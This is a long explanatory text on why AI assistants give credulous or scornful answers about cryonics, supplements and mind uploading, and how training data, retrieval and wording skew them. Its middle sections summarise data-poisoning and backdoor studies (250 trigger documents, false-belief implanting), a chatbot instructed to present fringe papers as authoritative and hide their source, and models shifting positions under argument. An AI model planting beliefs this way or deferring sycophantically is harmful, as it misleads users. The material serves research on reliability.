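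The assistant should be most direct when someone plans to refuse treatment. Suppose a woman with a treatable cancer wants to decline chemotherapy because she expects a cryonics company to preserve her until there is a gentler cure. If her doctors give her a 70% chance of recovery and the chance of revival is about 1%, the assistant should use those numbers to tell her that she would be giving up nearly all of her chance of living. "I'm not here to persuade you" would be a terrible reply. The decision is still hers, but she should discuss it with her doctors first. If someone talks about ending their life early so that their brain can be preserved in better condition, the assistant should respond to the danger to the person and leave cryonics aside.

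A dying person may have little time or energy for a chain of five conditions. "It probably won't work, and nobody knows how to revive anyone" is enough to begin with. If he still wants to try, he needs to know that delays after death cause damage and that he must tell his family and doctors about his plans now.

A grieving person may have no decision left to make. A father whose daughter is in cryonic storage might ask whether he will see her again. Nothing he does depends on whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%, so the assistant can leave the number out unless he wants it. But it cannot say yes. OpenAI rules out even white lies meant to comfort people. The assistant can honestly say, "Nobody knows how to bring her back, and it may never be possible. I'm so sorry," and then ask him about her.

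### Rewriting two bad answers

A user writes, "My dad wants to be frozen when he dies. Is he being conned?" The left column contains a scornful reply, and the middle column contains a rewrite of it.

| Scornful | Rewritten | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Your father has fallen for a scam." | "It probably won't work, but that doesn't make it a con. I'd worry more if the company has promised him that he will be revived." | The original accuses the company of fraud without evidence. The new version says what would be a warning sign. |
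| "Cryonics is pseudoscience for people who can't accept death." | "Nobody has ever revived a person after this kind of storage, and nobody knows how to." | A fact that the user can check replaces a label and a guess about motives. |
| "Frozen tissue is simply dead." | "Supporters know that the cells have stopped working. They hope that the brain's structure still holds his memories and that someone will learn to repair it." | It gives the argument that her father would probably make, so that she can discuss it with him. |
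| "He should see a financial adviser and a therapist." | "If the cost would affect your family, ask for the full price in writing and what happens to the money if the company closes." | The original implies that he is ill. The new advice is specific to the decision. |

Another user asks, "Should I add taurine to my supplements?" This time the original reply is credulous.

| Credulous | Rewritten | Reason for the change |
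|---|---|---|
| "Great choice!" | "I wouldn't take it in the hope of living longer." | Praise reads as endorsement, and the user needs the verdict first. |
| "Taurine falls by up to 80% as we age," | "A 2023 study reported that taurine in the blood falls with age, but a larger one in 2025 found that it stayed the same or rose." | The original leaves out the later and larger study. |
| "and restoring it has been shown to extend lifespan by up to 12%." | "In the 2023 study, mice given taurine lived 10–12% longer. No trial has tested whether people do." | "Restoring" assumes a deficiency, and the original never mentions mice. |
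| "Many longevity experts take it." | (Cut) | What enthusiasts swallow is not evidence that it works. |
| "More research is needed, but it may well add healthy years to your life." | "I'd be more interested if several laboratories repeated the mouse result. Do you take any medicines?" | The original hedge would fit any supplement on sale. The new version names the research that would matter and checks for a risk that the user may not have considered. |

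## How advocates' writing enters answers through training and search

A credulous answer about taurine can read like a seller's web page, and sometimes it came from one. Advocates' writing can reach an answer through pretraining, when the model learns from it, or through retrieval, when the model reads it just before replying. A developer has to find out which route the writing took, because a better search engine won't change what the model has already learned.

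### How volume could shape a model's beliefs

During pretraining, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Over many passages, the model predicts best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

Suppose the training text contains 900 pages by advocates saying that a preserved brain keeps its memories and 100 pages by critics saying that it doesn't. If the model cannot tell the two kinds of page apart and gives "it does" a probability of p, its average error on these pages is −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p = 0.9. The model would therefore favour "it does" by nine to one, whether or not the claim is true.

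Now suppose the model has picked up signs of which sources are reliable, so a critical page counts 20 times as much as an advocate's page. The totals become 900 for the advocates and 2,000 for the critics, and the probability falls to 31%. With a weight of nine, it would be 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show that volume can matter even when each advocate's page carries little weight.

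If the 900 pages all paraphrase the same 30 essays, a careful reader would count them as 30 sources against 100, or 23% of the total. Developers commonly remove near-identical pages before training, but paraphrases are much harder to catch.

The calculation leaves out context. A pretrained model predicts more enthusiasm after the opening lines of a cryonics magazine and more doubt after those of a cryobiology paper. Post-training then teaches the model to write as an assistant, and its answer may depend on which kind of text that style most resembles.

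The volume hypothesis is that advocates write so much that assistants become too favourable to their claims. This is plausible, but volume could also make assistants less favourable. Many people who mention cryonics in passing are joking about frozen heads, and models are trained on those jokes too.

### Experiments with conflicting text

The toy calculation is fairly accurate when a model has no way to judge its sources. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) gave small open models further training on 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France, and varied how much of the text contained a false answer. With 10% false text, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. With 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and with 90% or more, over 55%. Typically another quarter to a third of the answers were unclear. Among the rest, the share of false answers roughly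 matched the share of false text.

As the share of false text in training rose, the models gave more wrong answers and fewer right ones, while the proportion of unclear answers hardly changed. They mostly gave one side's answer instead of reporting the dispute. However, the models were small, and this stage of their training contained only the disputed facts. The researchers also wrote the true and false claims in the same range of styles, from forum posts to academic prose, so the models could not use style to tell them apart.

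Each additional page seems to matter less. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training an open model, Qwen3-8B, on 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500, so the last 400 documents added only four percentage points. If advocates' essays work similarly, a community's five-hundredth essay on a claim would affect a model's belief much less than an early one.

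A text's style has a modest effect on which claims a model favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. When newspaper-style and social-media-style texts disagreed, one model preferred the newspaper's version 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. It preferred correct spelling to poor spelling by a similar margin. These preferences give little protection against cryonics advocates' claims, because many advocates write formal, carefully spelled essays with references.

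Li and colleagues also tested source labels. They began some of the biographies with the names of invented newspapers and had other texts confirm one group of newspapers nine times as often as its rivals. The model learned to prefer that group's version of a fact even when no other text confirmed it. The same method could reverse an existing preference. The model came to favour novels over newspapers when nine texts agreed with the novel-style version for every one that agreed with the newspaper-style version.

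This could help well-informed advocates more than cranks. A cryonics site may describe ice damage, cryoprotectants and the blood–brain barrier just as textbooks do. A model that learns to rely on the site for those subjects might also rely on its claims about repair, which no textbook covers. Nobody has tested this on real text, and Li and colleagues caution that results from invented biographies may not hold for real text.

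### What 250 documents can do

A much-quoted study seems to show that the volume of text hardly matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch and added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 of them, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters.

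The trigger-phrase experiment doesn't show that 250 essays could make a model endorse cryonics. The phrase had no other meaning for the model to unlearn, and no critics were writing about it. A claim about preserved brains has to compete with whatever else people have written on the subject. In a related experiment, further training on clean text also slowly weakened a planted behaviour.

The finding does matter for subjects that only advocates cover. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text did not dilute the planted behaviour. If only advocates describe how machines might repair a brain, billions of pages about football and cooking may not dilute their account either. The two kinds of experiment are therefore compatible. The share of pages on each side matters a great deal when pages disagree, but a few hundred pages may be enough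 to shape a model's answers if nobody contradicts them.

### Beliefs that nobody states

Besides arguing their case, advocates write about choosing a provider, telling their parents and wearing a bracelet that lists whom a hospital should call. A 2026 experiment suggests that such writing could convey a belief without stating it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one belief about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable, but almost never named it.

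The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire on topics the training had not covered, including how to cope with problems and how to explain events. The models chose the reply that expressed the trained belief 14–24 percentage points more often than before. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable also answered factual questions with "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

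Between half and four-fifths of the effect remained when the researchers presented the same sentences as another person's thoughts or as worksheet examples. Mixing in reactions from a second belief weakened the effect.

These were beliefs about the self, and nobody has shown that a model would absorb a belief about cryobiology in this way. The training also resembled post-training more than pretraining, because the strongest effect came from reactions written as the model's own replies. The practical risk is therefore probably greatest in post-training. If a developer's sample answers discuss when revival will happen rather than whether it will, the model may learn optimism from them even if they never state that revival is likely, and a reviewer who checks only the factual claims would miss the problem.

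### Does the mainstream dominate technical text?

Collins and colleagues give the best reason to doubt the volume hypothesis. They argue that models usually repeat mainstream science because "in technical domains, the mainstream dominates the internet". They offer no counts, but they are surely right about gravitational waves, on which physicists have written far more than dissenters have. They also concede that a change in the balance of online discussion could alter models' answers without anyone tampering with the models.

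Mainstream scientists may dominate a field but have written very little about the sub-claim a user raises. The table is a guess at where each kind of text is common.

| Case | Mainstream text is probably plentiful | Advocates probably wrote most of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Cryonics | What deep cooling does to cells and organs | How anyone might repair and revive a preserved person |
| Supplements | Large trials of vitamin D and omega-3 | Which NMN product to buy, and how people feel on it |
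| Mind uploading | How neurons signal, and how researchers map their connections | When people will upload, and what life would be like afterwards |

Cryonics repair is a data void, because few authoritative pages about it exist. Researchers have published a great deal about supplements, but sellers and enthusiasts have probably published more. For mind uploading, novels and films add a third body of text, whose writers may have no view on whether it could work.

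No one appears to have published a count of advocates' share of the training text for any of the three cases. The volume hypothesis is therefore a reasonable worry with a plausible mechanism but no direct evidence. Claims that assistants treat cryonics too leniently because cryonicists write so much are guesses, as are claims that mainstream writing outweighs theirs.

### What a model does with the pages it finds

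When an assistant uses retrieval, it turns the user's question into one or more searches, a search engine ranks the results, and the model reads some of them and writes an answer. Advocates can gain influence at each stage. A question that uses their vocabulary, such as "biostasis" or "NAD+ booster", is more likely to bring up their pages. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve their search rankings that university departments mostly lack.

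Models take some account of who wrote a page. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the information from the less credible source could reverse this preference.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) is a little more reassuring. After a model had read one document on each side, further paraphrases of one side still moved its answer, but the effect of each additional paraphrase shrank quickly. Documents with distinct content had more effect than paraphrases. Text that came early also had a disproportionate influence on the answer.

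Suppose a search about cryonics returns eight pages from providers and supporters, then a cryobiologist's article and a news report. On this evidence, a model would probably give the cryobiologist more weight than any single supporter, but the supporters would benefit from repetition and from appearing first. It would help if the eight pages shared enough wording for the model to recognise them as one argument.

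### Copilot's answers about supplements

*Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of sources for any of the three cases. Between July and September 2023, the researchers asked each of the three modes of Microsoft's Copilot the same kind of question as in the ChatGPT study described earlier, about 30 supplements and six conditions, and collected 540 answers.

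Copilot called the supplement effective in 220 answers. At most nine of those can have been right, because doctors who reviewed the evidence had found only three effective pairings, such as turmeric for joint pain. Overall, about 33% of Copilot's answers matched the evidence, compared with 55.6% for ChatGPT running GPT-4 in the same months. Copilot also used GPT-4 but added live web search. The comparison suggests that search made the answers worse, although the two products may have differed in other ways.

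Of the 3,081 citations in the answers, 72.7% led to sources that the researchers classed as unverified, mostly blogs and other unregulated medical sites. In about a tenth of the answers, at least one cited page did not support the claim it was cited for.

The 72.7% doesn't measure advocates' influence. It includes links to Bing's own results pages, which made up 7.7% of all citations, and leaves out manufacturers' sites, which the researchers counted as verified. Counting those sites as unverified would raise the unverified share to 80.5%. The researchers identified only about 10% of citations as links to manufacturers' or shops' sites, but nobody checked how many of the blogs belonged to people with something to sell.

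Liu and colleagues also found that Copilot's accuracy varied by condition, from 19% of answers correct on constipation to 49% on cancer. Unregulated sites supplied about 70% of the citations on constipation and 55% of those on cancer. The researchers suggest that Copilot found less misinformation about cancer because sellers rarely market supplements for it. That fits the volume hypothesis, but the joint pain result fits it poorly, since 48% of those answers were correct even though glucosamine and similar products for joints are among the most familiar supplements on sale.

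### Newer audits

The Copilot data are more than three years old, and both the models and the search tools have improved much since then. Newer counts exist but do not repeat the study. 5WPR (2026), a public-relations firm, collected 288 answers about multivitamins from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity on 30 September. Healthline, a health publisher, was a source in 62.5% of them, and the most-cited manufacturer's own site was a source in 10.4%. These sources look better than a list of blogs, but the firm has a commercial interest in the subject and did not assess whether the answers were correct. It also found that the assistants cited comparison pages, which can be shopping guides, more than brands' own sites.

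*LLM benchmark flags limits in personalised longevity advice*, a trade summary of a 2025 study, reports that retrieval does not reliably improve advice on ageing and recommends choosing the retrieved sources carefully. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the five-chatbot audit of February 2025 also included requests for scientific references, but ageing was not among its five subjects. No audit seems to have counted the sources that assistants cite on cryonics or uploading.

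The best recent evidence on data voids comes from research on political disinformation. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on false Russian claims and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked sites. The company NewsGuard had earlier reported a 33% rate of repeated falsehoods.

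Chatbots cited the Pravda network almost exclusively when answering very specific prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots did so mainly because they found little else, and less because of deliberate flooding. But the two explanations overlap, since a propagandist who wants to be cited has good reason to write about things that nobody else covers.

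Thirty answers cited the network without using it to support the false claim, and about a third of these presented its stories as one side of "conflicting reports". An assistant could easily create the same false balance between a cryonics company's page and a cryobiologist's.

Someone can also create a data void by inventing a subject. Researchers published information about "bixonimania", a made-up condition supposedly causing sore eyes after too much screen time. Several popular chatbots then described it as real, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* notes that the material was obviously false to a human reader.

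Most questions about cryonics will not be as bad as this, because it is a real practice with critics. The risk is greatest with narrow questions, such as how a provider's team protects the brain in the first hour after death. The provider is the best source on what its team does but a poor source on how well the procedure works. An assistant that finds only the provider's page can describe what the team does and say that it found no independent evidence on how well the procedure works.

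### A chatbot built on ten fringe papers

Collins and colleagues went further and gave a model only fringe sources. They built two custom chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one about gravitational waves and one about the fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each chatbot ten papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative science. Two physicists put 11 questions to the custom chatbots and to ordinary ChatGPT and marked the answers out of ten.

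Ordinary ChatGPT's answers earned marks between 6 and 10, while the custom chatbots' answers earned between 0 and 2. When asked whether an exact mathematical formula gives the fine-structure constant, ordinary ChatGPT replied that there were only speculative numerical fits, but a custom chatbot said there were several such formulas and listed them fluently. The researchers who were not physicists could not have told which answers were wrong.

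The low marks may mainly show that the model followed instructions. Collins and colleagues told the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, to avoid comparing them with mainstream work, and to give no references that would lead back to viXra. They report no run with the papers but without those instructions, so the results do not show that ten fringe papers can mislead a model by themselves.

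Two more versions would separate the effect of the papers from that of the instructions. One would use the same papers with a neutral instruction, such as "use these documents where they help", and the other would use the hostile instructions with ten mainstream papers. If the neutral version scored 7 and the original scored 1, the hostile instructions would be causing most of the drop in score.

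The experiment still shows that people can do this without access to the model's training. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and writing the instructions took a few more. A supplement company could just as easily build a "longevity adviser" from its own brochures, and customers would see the same fluent style they know from ordinary ChatGPT.

### How to measure the skew

Research on state media offers a good template for measuring advocates' influence, because each of its steps has an equivalent for fringe science. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted propaganda in training text, trained a model on more of it, and then looked for its effects in commercial assistants.

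Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for long passages that matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of all documents, and in up to 24% of documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Advocates' share of all training text will be tiny, so a researcher should measure their share of the pages about cryonics or, better still, about a single sub-claim.

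Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other people had copied the text. A list of websites is quicker to use. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) used one and found 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb, another open collection, where they made up as much as 17.8% of the text in Uyghur. But for cryonics, a list of providers' sites would miss forum posts, guest articles and copied essays. A safer method would be to draw a random sample of pages that mention the subject and have people classify them by author, sub-claim and position. If the true share were near 90%, about 860 pages would be enough to estimate it to within two percentage points. The researcher should also record how many pages merely repeat others.

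Varying the share of advocates' text in a model's training can show whether that text changes its answers, which a count cannot. Waight and colleagues gave an open model further training on three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random web pages. All three made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers than the original almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

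For cryonics, the three sets could be advocates' essays, neutral articles on the same topics, and random pages. Researchers could also keep the number of pages on cryonics fixed and make advocates' essays 10%, 50% or 90% of them. They should then ask the model about each sub-claim separately. A model that became more confident that brain structure can survive preservation might have learned something true. If it also became confident that someone will repair the brain, it would have adopted a belief that the essays' evidence doesn't support.

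Some developers release both the pretrained model and the finished assistant, so researchers can compare the two. If the pretrained model's text is optimistic about revival and the assistant's answers are doubtful, post-training has probably counteracted the advocates' text. If only the assistant's answers are optimistic, the developer should check the sample answers and ratings used in post-training. Pretrained models continue a text and do not reliably answer questions, so researchers would need to try several openings, such as ones from an encyclopaedia, a journal and a fan magazine.

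Assistants' answers can also be compared across languages. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a research summary by Waight, Yang and colleagues, reports that human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of pairs. Cryonics advocates have probably written much more in English than in Greek. If assistants were consistently more hopeful about cryonics in English, that would suggest that advocates' writing had influenced the answers. It would not prove it, because what Greek and English speakers write about death may differ in many other ways.

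### Changing the training text

The most obvious remedy is to remove advocates' pages before training. This would lose very little in the case of shops that copy one another's claims about NMN. It would lose much more in the case of cryonics, because the advocates include many of the people who know the technical literature best. The survey of practitioners by McKenzie and colleagues cites journal articles alongside Cryonics magazine, a newsletter and the Brain Preservation Foundation's website. Its references include two articles by Ralph Merkle on repairing the brain, one in a journal and one in the magazine, and a filter based on publication would keep the first and delete the second.

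Removing everything that advocates wrote from the training data would also remove some of the best evidence against cryonics, including the study of distorted cell membranes that Andrew McKenzie co-wrote. The model would then be unable to explain the advocates' argument to a user who asked for it. Removing the text's influence after training is even harder. Waight and colleagues cite work suggesting that this cannot easily be done without damaging the model.

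Reducing repetition is a better option. In the toy example, counting the 900 pages as the 30 essays they came from lowers the probability from 90% to 23% without losing any arguments. But it is hard to remove paraphrases without also deleting articles that add a new experiment.

Developers could also label the sources. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the label should come before the text, because when they put the newspaper's name at the end of each biography, the model did not learn to distinguish the reliable group from the other. A label such as "published by a company that sells this service" would give the model a reason to discount a claim. But somebody has to write the labels, and a developer that marked every cryonics supporter as unreliable would build in the dismissiveness it should try to avoid.

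A developer could also add critical text. If there are 900 pages by advocates and 100 by critics, deleting 800 of the advocates' pages or adding 800 critical ones would even the balance, and adding pages would preserve the technical detail. But an even balance is not the aim when the evidence is unequal, and few critical pages about repair exist. The developer could have a model write more. That would probably work, since training on documents can instil even false beliefs, but it would train the model on the company's own opinion about an unsettled question. Using model-written pages is easier to defend when they state plain facts, such as that nobody has revived a person after cryonic preservation.

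### Changing the search

Search is easier to fix, because a developer can change it without retraining the model. An assistant can run a second search for sources the first is likely to miss, using a query such as "NMN randomised trial" or "Society for Cryobiology position statement". It can group pages that repeat one another and treat each group as one source. Since early text has extra influence, the assistant could also read the results in two orders and check whether its answer changes. This would make replies slower and more expensive.

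A list of approved sites is less promising. The Copilot study's category of verified sources included supplement manufacturers, so a list can easily mistake an official-looking site for a disinterested one. For cryonics, a strict list might leave the assistant with almost nothing to read. It would be better to let the assistant read the advocates' pages and tell the user who wrote them: "Most of what I found on this comes from companies that offer the service." Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could show a warning when a query falls into a data void, and pass it on to the assistant. Some already show users such warnings, but inconsistently.

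The most useful remedy may be for experts to publish the missing criticism themselves. The Society for Cryobiology, for example, could publish a detailed page on what current methods preserve in a human brain, what they damage and what nobody has tested. A developer or a research funder might have to pay for it, but it would cost little compared with training a model. In the toy example, the page would only raise the number of critical pages in the training text from 100 to 101, against 900 favorable ones, but it could be one of the handful that an assistant reads before it answers.

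## How question wording and product settings change the answer

A model can answer the same question differently even when its training and the pages it reads stay the same. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two volunteers who told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised getting immediate medical help. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested resting in a dark room, which could have been fatal. "Suddenly" may explain part of the difference, since sudden onset is a warning sign, but the researchers do not know. In questions about cryonics or NMN, equally small changes in wording could make an answer more credulous or more scornful.

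### Open and closed questions

The five-chatbot audit of February 2025 compared two kinds of question. Nicholas Tiller and six colleagues asked each chatbot 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject graded the answers, calling an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

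Closed questions, such as "Does eating sugar cause cancer?", often had one correct answer, while open-ended questions usually called for a list. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. In *When AI gets health questions wrong*, Jeukendrup, one of the audit's co-authors, suggests that they leave more room for speculation, unsupported advice and false balance. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026), Tiller gave an example of false balance. He said that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had answered a question about COVID-19 vaccines as though scientists were still debating whether the vaccines protect against severe illness.

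Built-in assumptions may be another reason. "Which supplements are best for overall health?" assumes that some are worth taking, and "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?" assumes that there are benefits. A chatbot that answers with a list or an amount has accepted the assumption. Tiller said that the chatbots rarely challenged a question. The audit cannot show which explanation matters more, because its open and closed questions were not two versions of the same questions. A researcher could find out by asking "Does NMN lengthen human life?", "What does NMN do to human lifespan?" and "How does NMN lengthen human life?" The second and third questions are both open-ended, but only the third assumes an effect.

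Closed questions are safer only when they have an accepted answer. "Will cryonics work, yes or no?" pushes an assistant towards a flat "no" that nobody can justify, so the assistant should say "probably not" instead of choosing either option.

### How far the audit applies to newer models

*AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the versions tested as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 (in Meta AI), ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2, all far behind current models. The study also used questions designed to push chatbots towards bad advice, so even with these older models, fewer than half of the answers to ordinary questions would probably have been problematic.

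Grok probably gave 29 problematic answers out of 50, counting both somewhat and highly problematic ones, although BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports all 29 as highly problematic. If that were right, Grok would account for well over half of the 49 highly problematic answers from all five chatbots, but Tiller and his colleagues found that its excess was only just statistically significant.

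Newer models make fewer errors on ordinary medical questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study of answers about a wrist injury, found no inaccurate statements in 22 answers from ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity. Eight of the 22 answers from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash contained at least one inaccurate statement, but none was harmful.

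There is a stronger commercial interest in misleading people about stem cell treatments than about wrist ligaments, because private clinics sell the treatments for conditions they may not help. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, and that the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private providers. This case is closer to that of supplements, and it suggests that better models have not solved the problem.

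Even identical wording can produce different advice, so a user who asks once can't tell how typical the answer is. *Evaluating sports nutrition advice provided by general-purpose large language models* asked five chatbots the same questions ten times each, on behalf of women training for marathons. On supplements, GPT-5.3 Instant mentioned nitrate and beta-alanine in all ten answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned nitrate in five and beta-alanine in seven.

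### Scientific and spiritual vocabulary

A claim's vocabulary can affect which source a model rates as more credible. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models meaningless New Age statements and attributed each to a physicist or a spiritual leader. In an earlier survey across 24 countries, people had rated such statements as more credible when they came from the scientist, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale in the sample Guan used. The models mostly favoured the spiritual leader. GPT-5 rated the leader 0.92 points higher when it answered as itself.

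Guan then kept the sentence structures and replaced the spiritual terms with words such as "entropy" and "decoherence". The new statements were just as empty, but GPT-5 now rated the scientist 0.36 points higher. Across the models, the ratings reversed mainly because the spiritual leader lost credibility when using the language of physics.

In another experiment, the models read about two villagers who forecast river levels. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster more credence on the natural causes of other local events, such as a fever, by 18 to 30 points out of 100. His advantage was at most six points on spiritual causes. When the better forecaster had the same record but credited a river spirit for his success, all six models gave his record less weight on natural causes too.

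Something similar might happen with cryonics. "Structural brain preservation" and "conquering death" can describe the same procedure, but a model might treat the first as a scientific proposal and the second as a statement of faith. Advocates who choose technical words would then get a more favorable answer than a grieving user who writes about seeing her husband again. Nobody has tested this, and Guan used only two statements of each kind. As a simple precaution, the assistant can restate the claim in plain words before judging it, for instance, "Could anyone revive a person whose brain was preserved at low temperature?"

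### Arguments, long conversations and long documents

Users often include an argument in the question, such as "Memories are physical, so why wouldn't cryonics work?" *Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) measured how arguments changed four older models' responses to 62 political statements, scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Mistral's average was −0.28 with no argument, 0.79 with an argument in favour and −0.58 with one against. The other models' responses also mostly shifted toward the argument, whether it came in the first message or the second.

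Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument can be reasonable, but GPT-4 wrote these arguments, so they probably contained little that was missing from the models' training data. If a familiar argument moves an answer by a whole point, the original answer did not properly reflect that argument.

The effect can be larger in longer conversations. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate each other for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 by presenting information, the figure rose to 72.7%. Most of these changes came in the early rounds.

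Models also changed their answers after reading, without anyone arguing with them. Geng and colleagues gave them up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then asked about subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models searched for their own material, none changed more than 10.8% of its answers, possibly because they read a wider range of views. Uploading a cryonics handbook and then asking for an opinion is much more like the first experiment.

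A model's answers would probably vary less on whether NMN raises NAD+ than on moral and political questions, which often have no agreed answer. Whether a preserved brain could be repaired may be more like the political questions, because experts have no settled view on it.

### Users who doubt the consensus

Models can also become firmer when a user disagrees. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, the July 2026 study that found no shift towards false balance, varied the user's attitude while keeping the question the same. On climate change, strong scepticism made a small Llama model use about three times as much language asserting the consensus. A separate model compared the Llama model's replies to sceptical and neutral users, and rated the reply to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs. Concern about the climate without any scepticism had almost no effect.

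Of the other two models, Qwen asserted the consensus somewhat more often but in a softer tone, while Mistral's answers hardly changed. Tests of Mistral's internal activity suggested that it barely detected the user's scepticism, so its steadiness was partly accidental. After five increasingly sceptical messages, it too became more assertive.

*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern, but weaker, in seven chatbot versions tested in late 2024. The chatbots countered conspiracy theories with facts in 78% of replies to leading questions, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", and 73% of replies to neutral ones.

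Restating the scientific consensus is better than giving in to the user, but it can come across as dismissive. If a user writes "I think climate change is overblown" and the assistant just replies that scientists overwhelmingly disagree, the user doesn't learn why they disagree. FitzGerald and colleagues quote a Perplexity reply that began with an apology, followed by "I must firmly correct a misconception in your query". The correction was accurate, but many people would stop reading there.

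A firmer answer about climate change is still true, but one about cryonics could overstate the consensus. The assistant would do better to respond to the user's reason, or ask for one if the user hasn't given any.

The firmness of responses also varied. When users were sceptical about vaccines, the Llama model's rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker. Over five messages about climate change, its corrections of myths grew stronger by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 3, while its statements of established facts weakened by 0.38. A sceptical user might therefore hear more about their errors and less about the facts as the conversation continues. The study covered only three small open models and few long conversations, so larger assistants may behave differently.

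These results are compatible with those of Kaur and of Geng and colleagues. The sceptical users mostly expressed an attitude on subjects with a strong consensus, whereas the other experiments supplied arguments on subjects without one. A long message in favour of cryonics may therefore be more likely to make a model agree than push back.

### The same model on different products

Users never see some of the settings that affect an answer. One is the system prompt, the instructions a company gives the model before the user's first message. Websites and apps may also add safety filters or send a question to a different version of the model. Developers who build their own products usually use a separate interface that doesn't include the website's instructions.

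Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, compared the two routes by asking models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific reliability of the pseudo-scientific claim that people evolved to favour those who share their ancestry and that migration and mixing erode the benefits. The claim extends accepted biology about helping close relatives to whole ethnic groups, an extension that the genetic evidence does not support. The models correctly rated two simpler statements about evolution, one accepted and one refuted, so their scores for this claim do not reflect general ignorance of biology.

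In November 2025, scores through the developer interface ranged from 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to about 75 for Grok 4.1 Fast. The table shows some average scores from February 2026.

| Model | Developer interface | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 48.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |

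The website's average of 5.5 comes from 15 attempts in which Grok 4.1 Fast answered 0 13 times and gave 40 and 42 in the other two. In one attempt it wrote 40 and then added a 0. Scarso and colleagues reasonably read this as a malfunction and not a judgement, so the low average does not show that the website had become properly sceptical. Still, a developer who had tested only one of the two routes would not have known what people using the other were seeing.

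Scores could also change without notice. In late October 2025, scores for the claim on Grok 4's website ranged from 10 to 92. About two weeks later, they were always between 70 and 75, while scores from the developer interface stayed at about 25. Musk had shared a post saying xAI had updated Grok's system prompts, but the company published no explanation, so outsiders can't confirm the cause.

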